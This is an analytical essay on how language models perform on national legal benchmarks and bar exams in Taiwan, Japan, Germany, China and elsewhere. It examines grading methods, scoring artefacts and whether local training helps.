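GPT-5.4 scored 86% on LegalBench, 80 out of 100 on BenGER's short German questions and 60 on the German journal cases. LegalBench counts correct answers, while an LLM judge awards the points in BenGER, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, the gap between the two German tests is much larger than the gap between LegalBench and the short German questions, so the type of task probably affects scores more than the country does.

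The strictness of the marking also affects scores. Han and colleagues tried three versions of their rubric on the same 200 answers to the Chinese cases. The first gave an average of 76.8, a stricter one gave 56.3, and the final version gave 71.3, while one of the lawyers awarded 75.5. Models averaged 72.6 on LegalScope's exams and 73.0 on its cases, but this match is uninformative, because a slightly stricter rubric would have removed it.

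Scores can also differ greatly between countries with the same legal tradition. In LegalScope, models averaged 82.5 on the British questions and 65.7 on the Australian ones. Both countries have common-law systems and use English, so the gap must come from the questions, the amount of training text about each country, or both. Even within the United States, the averages ranged from 64.3 on Californian questions set in a fictional state to 77.4 on questions from New York.

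Using identical facts removes some of these differences, but a small model still did far better on Chinese law than on German law in CrossLex, the test by Yang and colleagues. With court data, the tasks themselves can differ. Ovcharov points out, for example, that a Czech Constitutional Court decision and a Polish district court judgment are different kinds of legal act.

A ministry therefore cannot convert a model's American score into a local pass rate. It can know the local pass rate only if the model has taken the local test.

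### One model, first in Taiwan and last in Germany

Qwen3-235B seems to be a clear case of results that do not carry over from one test to another. It had the highest total of the 13 models on Taiwan's bar-exam essays, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In BenGER, it came last of 12 on the journal cases and the short questions, and next to last on the new cases.

Training language does not seem to be the main cause. Alibaba, a Chinese company, has probably trained its models on more Chinese legal text than German, yet its Qwen3-235B did poorly on two tests where that should have helped. It got 69.1% on Taiwan's multiple-choice questions, which are in Chinese, 12 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In LegalScope, it ranked 26th of 28 on the cases about Chinese law.

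A small experiment on traffic law suggests that training gains carry over better between countries that share a language. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) trained several language models on the German road traffic regulations, then tested them on other countries' traffic rules without further training. Scores rose by 0.041 to 0.158 on the Austrian test, which is also in German. On the Irish test, most models gained less, 0.002 to 0.082, and one got worse.

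The researchers conclude that differences in language hinder transfer more than differences in traffic rules. But they also attribute the Austrian advantage to the overlap between German and Austrian rules, and comparing Austria with Ireland cannot separate the two effects, because Austria is closer to Germany in both language and traffic rules. The same training also beat published results on four of seven English legal tasks from LexGLUE. Other details of the training could explain that result, but it gives no sign that training on German law makes a model worse at English legal texts.

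Grading is a more likely explanation for Qwen3-235B's win on the Taiwanese essays, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked. A bias towards their own answers would have hurt Qwen3-235B, so it does not explain the win. However, the judges' more detailed verdicts favour GPT-5. For each of 580 answer points, they recorded whether an essay was correct, partly correct, wrong or did not address the point. GPT-5 had 166 correct and 187 partly correct points, while Qwen3-235B had 115 and 204.

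Chen and colleagues allowed 70–100% of the marks for a correct point, 30–70% for a partly correct one and up to 30% for a wrong one. If every point were worth the same and earned the middle of its range, GPT-5 would have about 13% more marks than Qwen3-235B, which would rank fourth. The published totals cover four of the five exam years and give some points more weight, so Qwen3-235B may have done best where the most marks were available. Its first place is weak evidence because it depends so much on how the points are added up, and because no human examiner marked the models' essays.

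The German result is much better supported. On the 15 new cases, all six LLM judges placed Qwen3-235B tenth or eleventh of 12. Human reviewers gave its solutions 25.5 points out of 100, below the main judge's 41.9, though this comes from only eight reviews. The reasoning setting does not explain the low scores, since the model scored 41.3 with reasoning on and a sister version without it scored 37.8.

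Format could also have contributed, because the German rubric rewards a complete written opinion, while the Taiwanese one gives credit for each point an essay touches on. But the simplest explanation for much of the contrast is that the two tests compared different sets of models. Most of the models in the Taiwanese test date from 2024 and 2025. Those in BenGER are mainly from 2026, and the two oldest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4, are at the bottom of the table. A model that is equally good at law in both tests can rank first in one and last in the other if the second includes stronger models. Ranks in two countries are comparable only when the same models take both tests, and hardly any models took both of these.

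### Are the same topics hard everywhere?

The best comparison by topic is between Taiwan and Japan. In Taiwan's multiple-choice exams, constitutional law was the easiest of the five named areas for all 13 models. In JBE-QA, a set of true/false statements from the Japanese bar exam, Cao and colleagues found that the Constitution was the easiest or second-easiest of three subjects for all 26 models.

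Chen and colleagues suggest that constitutional law is easier because it has fewer provisions and changes less, which would also be true in Japan. But examiners may just set easier questions on the subject, and only candidates' scores by subject could rule that out.

The relative difficulty of legal subjects carries over less well. All 13 models did better on criminal than on civil law in Taiwan, but in Japan the two were about equally hard. Without worked examples, 11 models had their lowest score on Japan's Civil Code and 15 on its Penal Code. Reasoning also changed which code was harder. Among commercial models, six of the seven without reasoning were weakest on the Penal Code, and four of the six with reasoning were weakest on the Civil Code. A list of weak topics from one country may therefore be out of date for the next generation of models, even in that country.

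LegalBench cannot be used to extend the comparison to American law because it groups its tasks by type of reasoning rather than by area of law. A model's weakness in interpretation, for example, does not show whether the model will struggle with Taiwanese tax law.

### Do models trained for one country do better?

If scores do not carry over well, a government might prefer a model trained on local material. The cleanest way to test such a model is to compare it with the general model it was built from, because the two differ mainly in the extra training. JBE-QA's F1 scores allow this comparison for three Japanese models, whose extra training used general Japanese text, not specifically legal text.

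| Model | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| Swallow 3.1 70B (further trained on Japanese) | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.678 | 0.620 |
| Swallow 3.3 70B (further trained on Japanese) | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| ABEJA-V2 32B (further trained on Japanese) | 0.687 | 0.694 |

The Japanese versions always did better, but usually by less than 0.07 in F1. Even these small gains are hard to interpret, because a model can raise its F1 just by answering "true" more often. Since 47.6% of the statements are true, a program that always answers "true" would get an F1 of 0.645, more than Qwen2.5 32B scored without examples. Part of ABEJA's gain could therefore come from answering "true" more often. Cao and colleagues do not report accuracy, which would show whether it did.

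General commercial models did better than all of them. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning reached 0.814 without examples and 0.861 with four.

Two models that a Japanese research institute trained from scratch mainly on Japanese text were the weakest. Without examples, they scored 0.582 and 0.495, while random guessing would give about 0.488. With four examples, the smaller one fell to 0.244 because it began adding text about cash and extortion, the subject of the last example, and the scoring program treated most of its replies as "false". The lower score is therefore not a measure of its legal knowledge.

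Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment for Taiwan, reported in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*. They started from TAIDE, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 already trained further on Taiwanese text, and continued training it on legal text. The new training data was 56 billion tokens of Taiwanese laws and court documents, 41 billion tokens of German legal text, and 10 billion tokens of other material such as classical Chinese. They included German text because German law strongly influenced Taiwan's. They then taught the new model, LLAWA, to follow instructions and answer legal questions.

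The table shows accuracy (%) on 662 bar and judicial exam questions and on 1,854 disputed points from legal symposia of the Taiwan High Court. For each disputed point, the model must choose which argument to adopt.

| Model | Exam questions | Symposium questions |
|---|---|---|
| TAIDE (starting point) | 24.9 | 51.4 |
| LLAWA, first version | 25.4 | 53.5 |
| LLAWA, second version | 28.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (general) | 38.8 | 51.6 |
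| GPT-4 Turbo (general) | 53.9 | 49.4 |

After training on more than 100 billion additional tokens of text, the better version of LLAWA answered only 24 more of the 662 exam questions correctly than TAIDE, and the other version three more. TAIDE had scored at the level of random guessing, and the general Llama 3 model was 10 points ahead of both LLAWA versions. On the symposium questions, however, LLAWA did slightly better than TAIDE and clearly better than GPT-4 Turbo. Chen, Lian and colleagues did not train a version without the German material, so their results cannot show whether German law helped with Taiwanese law.

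They also tried a method that needs less computation, training only a small set of added parameters on examples of legal tasks. It raised a Mistral model's score on the exam questions from 27.2% to 37.8% but lowered Llama 3's from 38.8% to 36.6%. On 40 essay questions that GPT-4o marked, the Mistral model fell from 74.3 to 62.0 and Llama 3 from 68.3 to 51.4. The team suspects that narrow training damages general skills such as taking tests. Matching the training to the test's format can work much better, as it did for GPT-4.1 in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*.

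Chen and colleagues take a more favourable view of local training in TW-LegalBench. Llama-Taiwan 70B got 63.4% of their multiple-choice questions right, while the general Llama 3.1 405B, nearly six times its size, got 60.5%. But Breeze 7B, another Taiwanese model, got only 39.6%, compared with 49.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of the same size. The comparison does not include the models from which the Taiwanese ones were made, so differences between the original models may explain both results.

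Chen and colleagues write that Llama-Taiwan 70B beat OpenAI's larger gpt-oss 120B on the essays, but the judges' verdicts show that the two nearly tied. Llama-Taiwan made 55 correct and 184 partly correct points, and gpt-oss made 53 correct and 185 partly correct points. The clearest local advantage was in citing statutes for criminal judgments, where 9.9% of Llama-Taiwan 8B's citations were accurate, compared with 5.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Even 9.9% is far too low to rely on.

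Local training seems to help most where a task depends on remembering local material, such as statute numbers and typical criminal sentences. The prompt can also supply this knowledge. In the Korean benchmark KCL, providing the precedents removed most of a local model's lead over a general one. A government considering a local model should therefore test it alongside the general model it was built from and a leading general model, and give all three the relevant law.

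## Does passing a national law exam show that a model can do legal work?

The essay questions in TW-LegalBench come from the exams Taiwan uses to license lawyers, judges and prosecutors, so Chen and colleagues could compare the models' scores with those of human candidates. Five of the 13 models scored above the pass mark for lawyers, and three of them (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) came close to the average successful candidate. No model reached the pass mark for judges and prosecutors. Both groups of candidates answer the same questions, but the subjects are weighted differently, and only 1–2% of candidates pass the exam for judges and prosecutors, compared with 11% for lawyers. The top 3% of candidates for judge and prosecutor scored over 100 points higher, out of 800, than Qwen3-235B, the best model.

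### The essay that no model wrote

The human totals include an essay in Chinese, which the models did not write. To become a lawyer, a candidate needs more than 400 points in total and a place in the top third at the essay stage. Chen and colleagues removed the Chinese essay by subtracting each group's average mark for it from that group's average total. This lowers the lawyers' pass mark from 400 to about 350, out of 900 points for the legal subjects.

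The adjustment is reasonable but slightly inexact at the pass mark, because someone who only just passes probably writes a weaker Chinese essay than the average successful candidate. If that person earned 45 points for the essay rather than 50, the legal pass mark would be 355 rather than 350. The difference matters only for a model that scores very close to the pass mark.

The low pass mark, 350 out of 900 (39%), is more important. GPT-5 passed, but of the 580 points the examiners wanted in the five years of essays, it left out 185 and got 42 wrong. People who pass presumably leave out a good deal too, but they write under time limits and cannot advise clients on the strength of one exam alone.

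### Different examiners for people and models

Human examiners marked the human candidates, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their essay results therefore show whether models cover the reasoning examiners look for, not whether a human examiner would mark them above law graduates. They support this method by citing Cope and colleagues, who found high correlations between AI and professors' marks on US law exams. But AI marks can correlate closely with professors' marks and still be consistently higher or lower, which could change who passes.

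In *Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's marks for 100 legal texts correlated with those of human experts at 0.92 or more, but were also about 15% higher, on every measure. If the Taiwanese judges' marks were too high by the same proportion, a model with 400 points for law would have about 347 after correction and would fail.

Nobody knows whether the models' essays in Taiwan were marked accurately. Models used as graders were too generous to models' answers in the German and Polish studies described earlier. If the same happened in Taiwan, the finding that the models failed to qualify as judges is more reliable than the finding that they qualified as lawyers. Having examiners mark even 50 of the models' essays would show whether the original marks were too high. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) used expert marking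 for the written part of Japan's bar exam.

### How Qwen came first with fewer correct answers

Qwen3-235B had the highest total score, although GPT-5 had far more fully correct answer points. This is possible because answer points carry different marks and can earn partial credit. If a question has one point worth 20 marks and two worth 5 each, a model that gets only the two small points right earns 10 marks. A model that gets the large one 60% right and misses the others earns 12, with no point fully correct.

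The scores could also vary because judges choose the mark within each label. Even if every point were worth the same, GPT-5 could receive between 30% and 53% of the marks under the published labels, and Qwen between 24% and 49%.

The right measure depends on how the model will be used. Exam candidates earn marks for saying something relevant about every issue, but a lawyer who has to check and finish a model's draft would probably prefer a draft with more points that need no correction.

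### Do passing models really get 94% of citations wrong?

In the judgment-prediction task, the same models receive the facts of 535 criminal cases and must give the applicable provisions, the reasoning and the result. Llama-Taiwan 8B, which got fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions right, had the highest share of correct citations at 9.9%, compared with 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.6% for GPT-5 and 2.4% for Qwen3-235B. Of Sonnet's citations, 24.1% were to provisions that do not exist and 70.2% were to real provisions that did not apply.

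These figures are hard to take at face value. Sonnet answered 82.6% of the criminal-law exam questions correctly, and about half of its prison terms were within three months of the court's. To get that close, it presumably recognised the offence in many of the cases.

The matching rule is a likely reason. Chen and colleagues' program extracts each citation down to the article, paragraph, subparagraph and item, both from the judgment and from the model's answer, and then compares the two. They do not say whether the right article without its paragraph earns any credit. Suppose a court convicts someone of ordinary theft under Article 320, paragraph 1 of Taiwan's Criminal Code:

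| Model's citation | Exact match | Match on the article only |
|---|---|---|
| Article 320, paragraph 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Article 320 | Wrong | Correct |
| Article 320, paragraph 2 (unlawfully occupying land) | Wrong | Correct |
| Article 321 (aggravated theft) | Wrong | Wrong |

The exact rule is too strict in the second row, and the loose rule is too lenient in the third, where the model has named a different offence. A fair test would report both scores.

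The study of China's Civil Code by Huang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the looser rule would change scores. It required only the right article and the right version of the law, and all nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code. Those models were newer and had probably seen far more text about mainland law than about Taiwan's, but that hardly explains a more than tenfold difference. Llama-Taiwan's lead also fits the idea that the stricter rule lowers scores, because a model trained on many Taiwanese judgments would learn the form in which courts cite provisions.

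Exact matching probably accounts for much of the error rate, but not all of it. It does not easily explain why Sonnet cited so many provisions that do not exist, unless the program also counts a real article with a wrong paragraph number as non-existent. Rescoring the saved answers by article would settle this.

Some of the other results may have a similar cause. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never came within 50% of the court's fine, while Sonnet did so in 26.5% of cases. A score of exactly zero suggests that the two models left the fines out or wrote them in a form the program could not read.

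### Editing a Japanese contract

Much of a company lawyer's work has no counterpart in an exam. Fujita, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *LegalRikai*, built 100 tasks from Japanese corporate practice, 25 of each of four kinds. In the first, the model explains an amended statute and what it means for contracts. The other three ask it to revise a contract:

- The instruction gives the exact change, for example that subcontracting requires the client's prior written consent.
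- The instruction gives only an aim, for example to make the subcontracting clause more favourable to the client.
- The model receives the old and new text of a statute and must find and change the affected clauses. One amendment requires employers to state where they may later transfer an employee, so a contract that names only the Tokyo head office needs an addition.

The team included practising legal professionals at LegalOn Technologies, a company that sells contract software. Two of them marked each answer independently. The table shows their scores, from 0 to 1. For unnecessary changes, the score is the share of contracts in which the model made none.

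| Instruction | Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Followed the instruction | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact change | No unnecessary changes | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Aim only | Followed the instruction | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Aim only | No unnecessary changes | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Amended statute | Followed the instruction | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
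| Amended statute | No unnecessary changes | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The first two kinds of revision use the same contracts, so the drop is due to the instruction alone. When the instruction stated only an aim, Gemini made unnecessary changes in 60% of the contracts, up from none. Each such change takes up a lawyer's time, and one that goes unnoticed can alter the deal. With 25 contracts per task, though, the gap between Claude and Gemini in the fourth row is only four contracts.

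A multiple-choice exam would not reveal this weakness, because it doesn't test whether a model can leave a clause alone. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score on the Japanese bar-exam statements in JBE-QA, and all three models used legal terms without error in the statute task, but they still made unnecessary changes to clauses.

Fujita and colleagues also had the three models mark the answers. The models' average marks agreed fairly well with the human marks on whether a summary covered the main changes (a rank correlation of 0.68). They hardly agreed on whether a revised contract was still coherent, with correct clause numbers and cross-references (between −0.07 and 0.12). In two of the three revision tasks, nearly all the contracts were coherent, so the marks varied too little for a correlation to be informative. In the statute task only about a third were coherent and the correlation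 was still 0.12, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the weak agreement there.

The team's claim that ordinary benchmarks cannot predict practical performance needs more evidence. It is based on GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scoring 14.5 points below GPT-5 on a general science test but 25 points below it on explaining an amendment's effect on contracts. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, however. It was 32 points for leaving irrelevant matter out of summaries and only 9 for describing the amendments accurately, and GPT-5-nano did better than GPT-5 on one of the six measures. The table also appears to compare human marks for GPT-5 with model marks for GPT-5-nano, since the caption says that models did the marking but GPT-5's figures are identical to the human reviewers' marks.

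*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) offers stronger evidence, from October 2026. It describes an open model of the same name, specialised in Japanese law. With retrieval and voting over several attempts, the model cleared the pass marks of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 bar exams, which none of the three other open models did. On contract review, however, all four open models scored between 0.17 and 0.24, compared with a frontier score of 0.475. Specialisation added 6 to 12 exam points, or roughly 3–7% of the 175 available, but only 0.013 to the drafting score.

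### Chinese clients with untidy stories

An exam question supplies the relevant facts and little else. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 questions that are closer to what a lawyer hears. In 60 of them, a client describes a problem vaguely or leaves out something awkward, and the model earns points for asking about the missing facts. Another 750 ask for an analysis of a case. The last 40 ask for a court document based on a client's disorganised account, which may include unreasonable demands and wrong legal terms. Thirty-nine legal experts spent about three hours per question and wrote some 12,500 grading criteria.

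A sample case shows why the benchmark needed so many grading criteria. A couple divorce on paper to qualify for a property purchase, go on living together and then win a lottery. The correct conclusion is that each owns half of the prize. A model grading one answer gave it 76.5 points out of 80 without the criteria and 49 with them. Under the criteria, the answer earned all 10 points for the conclusion but only 5 of 20 for the statutes, and it did not explain why the couple had divorced.

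Gemini 3.0 Pro marked all the answers. The team chose it after three experts graded a sample from every field of law. Its marks correlated with theirs at 0.81 for case analysis, 0.72 for drafting and 0.86 for consultations. The table gives the percentage of available points for six of the 24 models in the results. The conclusion and statute scores are parts of the case analysis.

| Model | Consultation | Case analysis | Conclusion | Statutes | Drafting |
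|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 69.9 | 48.6 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 69.8 | 53.6 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.2 | 65.0 | 72.0 | 46.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (without extended reasoning) | 67.8 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 41.7 | 54.8 | 15.8 | 17.9 |

Every model scored higher on the conclusion than on the law behind it. Among these six, the gap was widest for GPT-4o, at 39 points, followed by GPT-5 at nearly 33. Five of the six models whose errors the team examined closely also cited repealed or outdated statutes. In drafting, models tended to do what the client asked even when it made no legal sense, such as suing on behalf of someone who has no right to sue. Exams seldom test whether a candidate would object to such a request.

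The overall ranking is less reliable than these patterns. GPT-5.2 comes first with 69.7%, but its drafting score is 68.6, while its scores for plaintiffs' documents (58.3) and defendants' documents (63.4) average 60.8. For every other model checked, the drafting score equals the average of those two scores. With a drafting score of 60.8, GPT-5.2 would fall just behind GPT-5. Drafting also counts for 30% of the overall score, although it makes up only 40 of the 850 questions. If every question counted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 would come first.

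### Errors that carry over from one step to the next

The steps in a judge's work depend on one another. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Exam essays test a shorter series of such steps, and an examiner can still award marks for the later ones after an early mistake, but in a real case that mistake could cause the wrong party to lose.

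Shi and colleagues found some sign of this. Leading models lost 6–8% on the reasoning part when a question required the reasoning in a fixed order. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) simulated a Chinese civil trial in five stages. Models played the participants, supported by a memory of earlier events and a search tool for statutes. The framework produced reliable judgments, particularly on how to divide liability. But the quality of the memory strongly affected the later stages, so the results depended partly on the system around the model, which law exams don't test.

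*ChJGBench* (2026) has models write judgments for 3,462 real Chinese cases and grades them on 13 dimensions. Models did better on criminal cases than on civil and administrative ones, where the claims and remedies vary more. Taiwan's judgment-prediction task contains only criminal cases, so it may test models on the kind of case they handle best. Legal models did not consistently beat large general ones, which is consistent with the results of local training in Taiwan.

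### What people without a lawyer leave out

An exam's author knows which facts matter and includes them, but a tenant or employee who asks a chatbot for help may not know which ones to mention. *LexPilot* (2026) tested this with 16 Chinese undergraduates, eight of them law students. Each read the facts of a real civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the plaintiff. The law students mentioned 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while the others mentioned 68.1% in messages almost as long. The sample is small, and real plaintiffs know their cases far better than someone who has read about one for two minutes. They also have reasons to hide things, which the experiment leaves out.

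A model may therefore pass the exam and still give a layperson bad advice, because the layperson leaves out the decisive fact and the model, as the Singapore benchmark showed, often does not ask for it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that no study has yet measured, across several areas of law, how much models' performance drops when the input reads as if written by someone without a lawyer. The model that does best on lawyers' questions may not do best on questions from the public.

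Zheng and colleagues try to fill part of this gap with measures meant for the public. They apply these measures to 17 models on 13 existing datasets in Chinese and English. One measure counts how many key points of a reference text appear in the model's text. DeepSeek-V3 averages 71.8 on the ordinary measures and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, only 45.7, but on key points Qwen gets 81.8 and DeepSeek 64.9. Zheng and colleagues suspect that some models fill their texts with keywords.

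A fifth of the legal reliability measure rewards the density and variety of professional legal terms, which is odd for a test aimed at the public. The prompts also ask for professional legal language. A tenant with a broken heater who wants to know whether to stop paying rent needs a list of steps, and more jargon would leave them worse off. To find out whether the public can use the answers, researchers would have to ask members of the public to read them and say what they would do next.

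### What exams still do well

Five models took both the Taiwanese exams and the Chinese practice test, which allows a small check on what an exam predicts. (The Qwen3-235B in the practice test is a slightly later version.)

| Model | Taiwan, multiple choice (%) | Taiwan, fully correct essay points (of 580) | Chinese practice test, overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9 | 160 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7 | 166 | 67.8 |
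| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0 | 160 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 115 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 52 | 35.8 |

GPT-4o was only three points behind Qwen3-235B on multiple choice, but it had fewer than half as many fully correct points on the essays and was 27 points behind on the practice test. The essays were therefore a much better indicator of the practice-test gap. Neither exam predicts how the first three models rank on the practice test, where their order is the reverse of their order on multiple choice. A comparison of five models across two different legal systems can't prove much, but the pattern agrees with LegalScope, where exam scores separated strong models from weak ones but did little to rank the strong ones.

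Exams are also practical to use. The state has already paid for the questions, multiple-choice answers can be graded against the official key without a model judge, and thousands of people have sat the same paper. Law firms rarely have anything comparable for contract review. Exams also reveal gaps in legal knowledge that good drafting cannot make up for, such as believing that a 16-year-old can never buy a phone without her parents' consent.

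The Japanese and Chinese work tests covered models from 2025, and today's would do better. But in Vals AI's test of complete legal assignments in English, the best model of November 2026 passed only 27%. A firm choosing among 20 models could use the newest bar-exam essays to cut the list to four or five. It could then give each of those the same 50 contracts from its own files, with instructions as vague as the ones its clients send, and have two lawyers count the changes nobody asked for.
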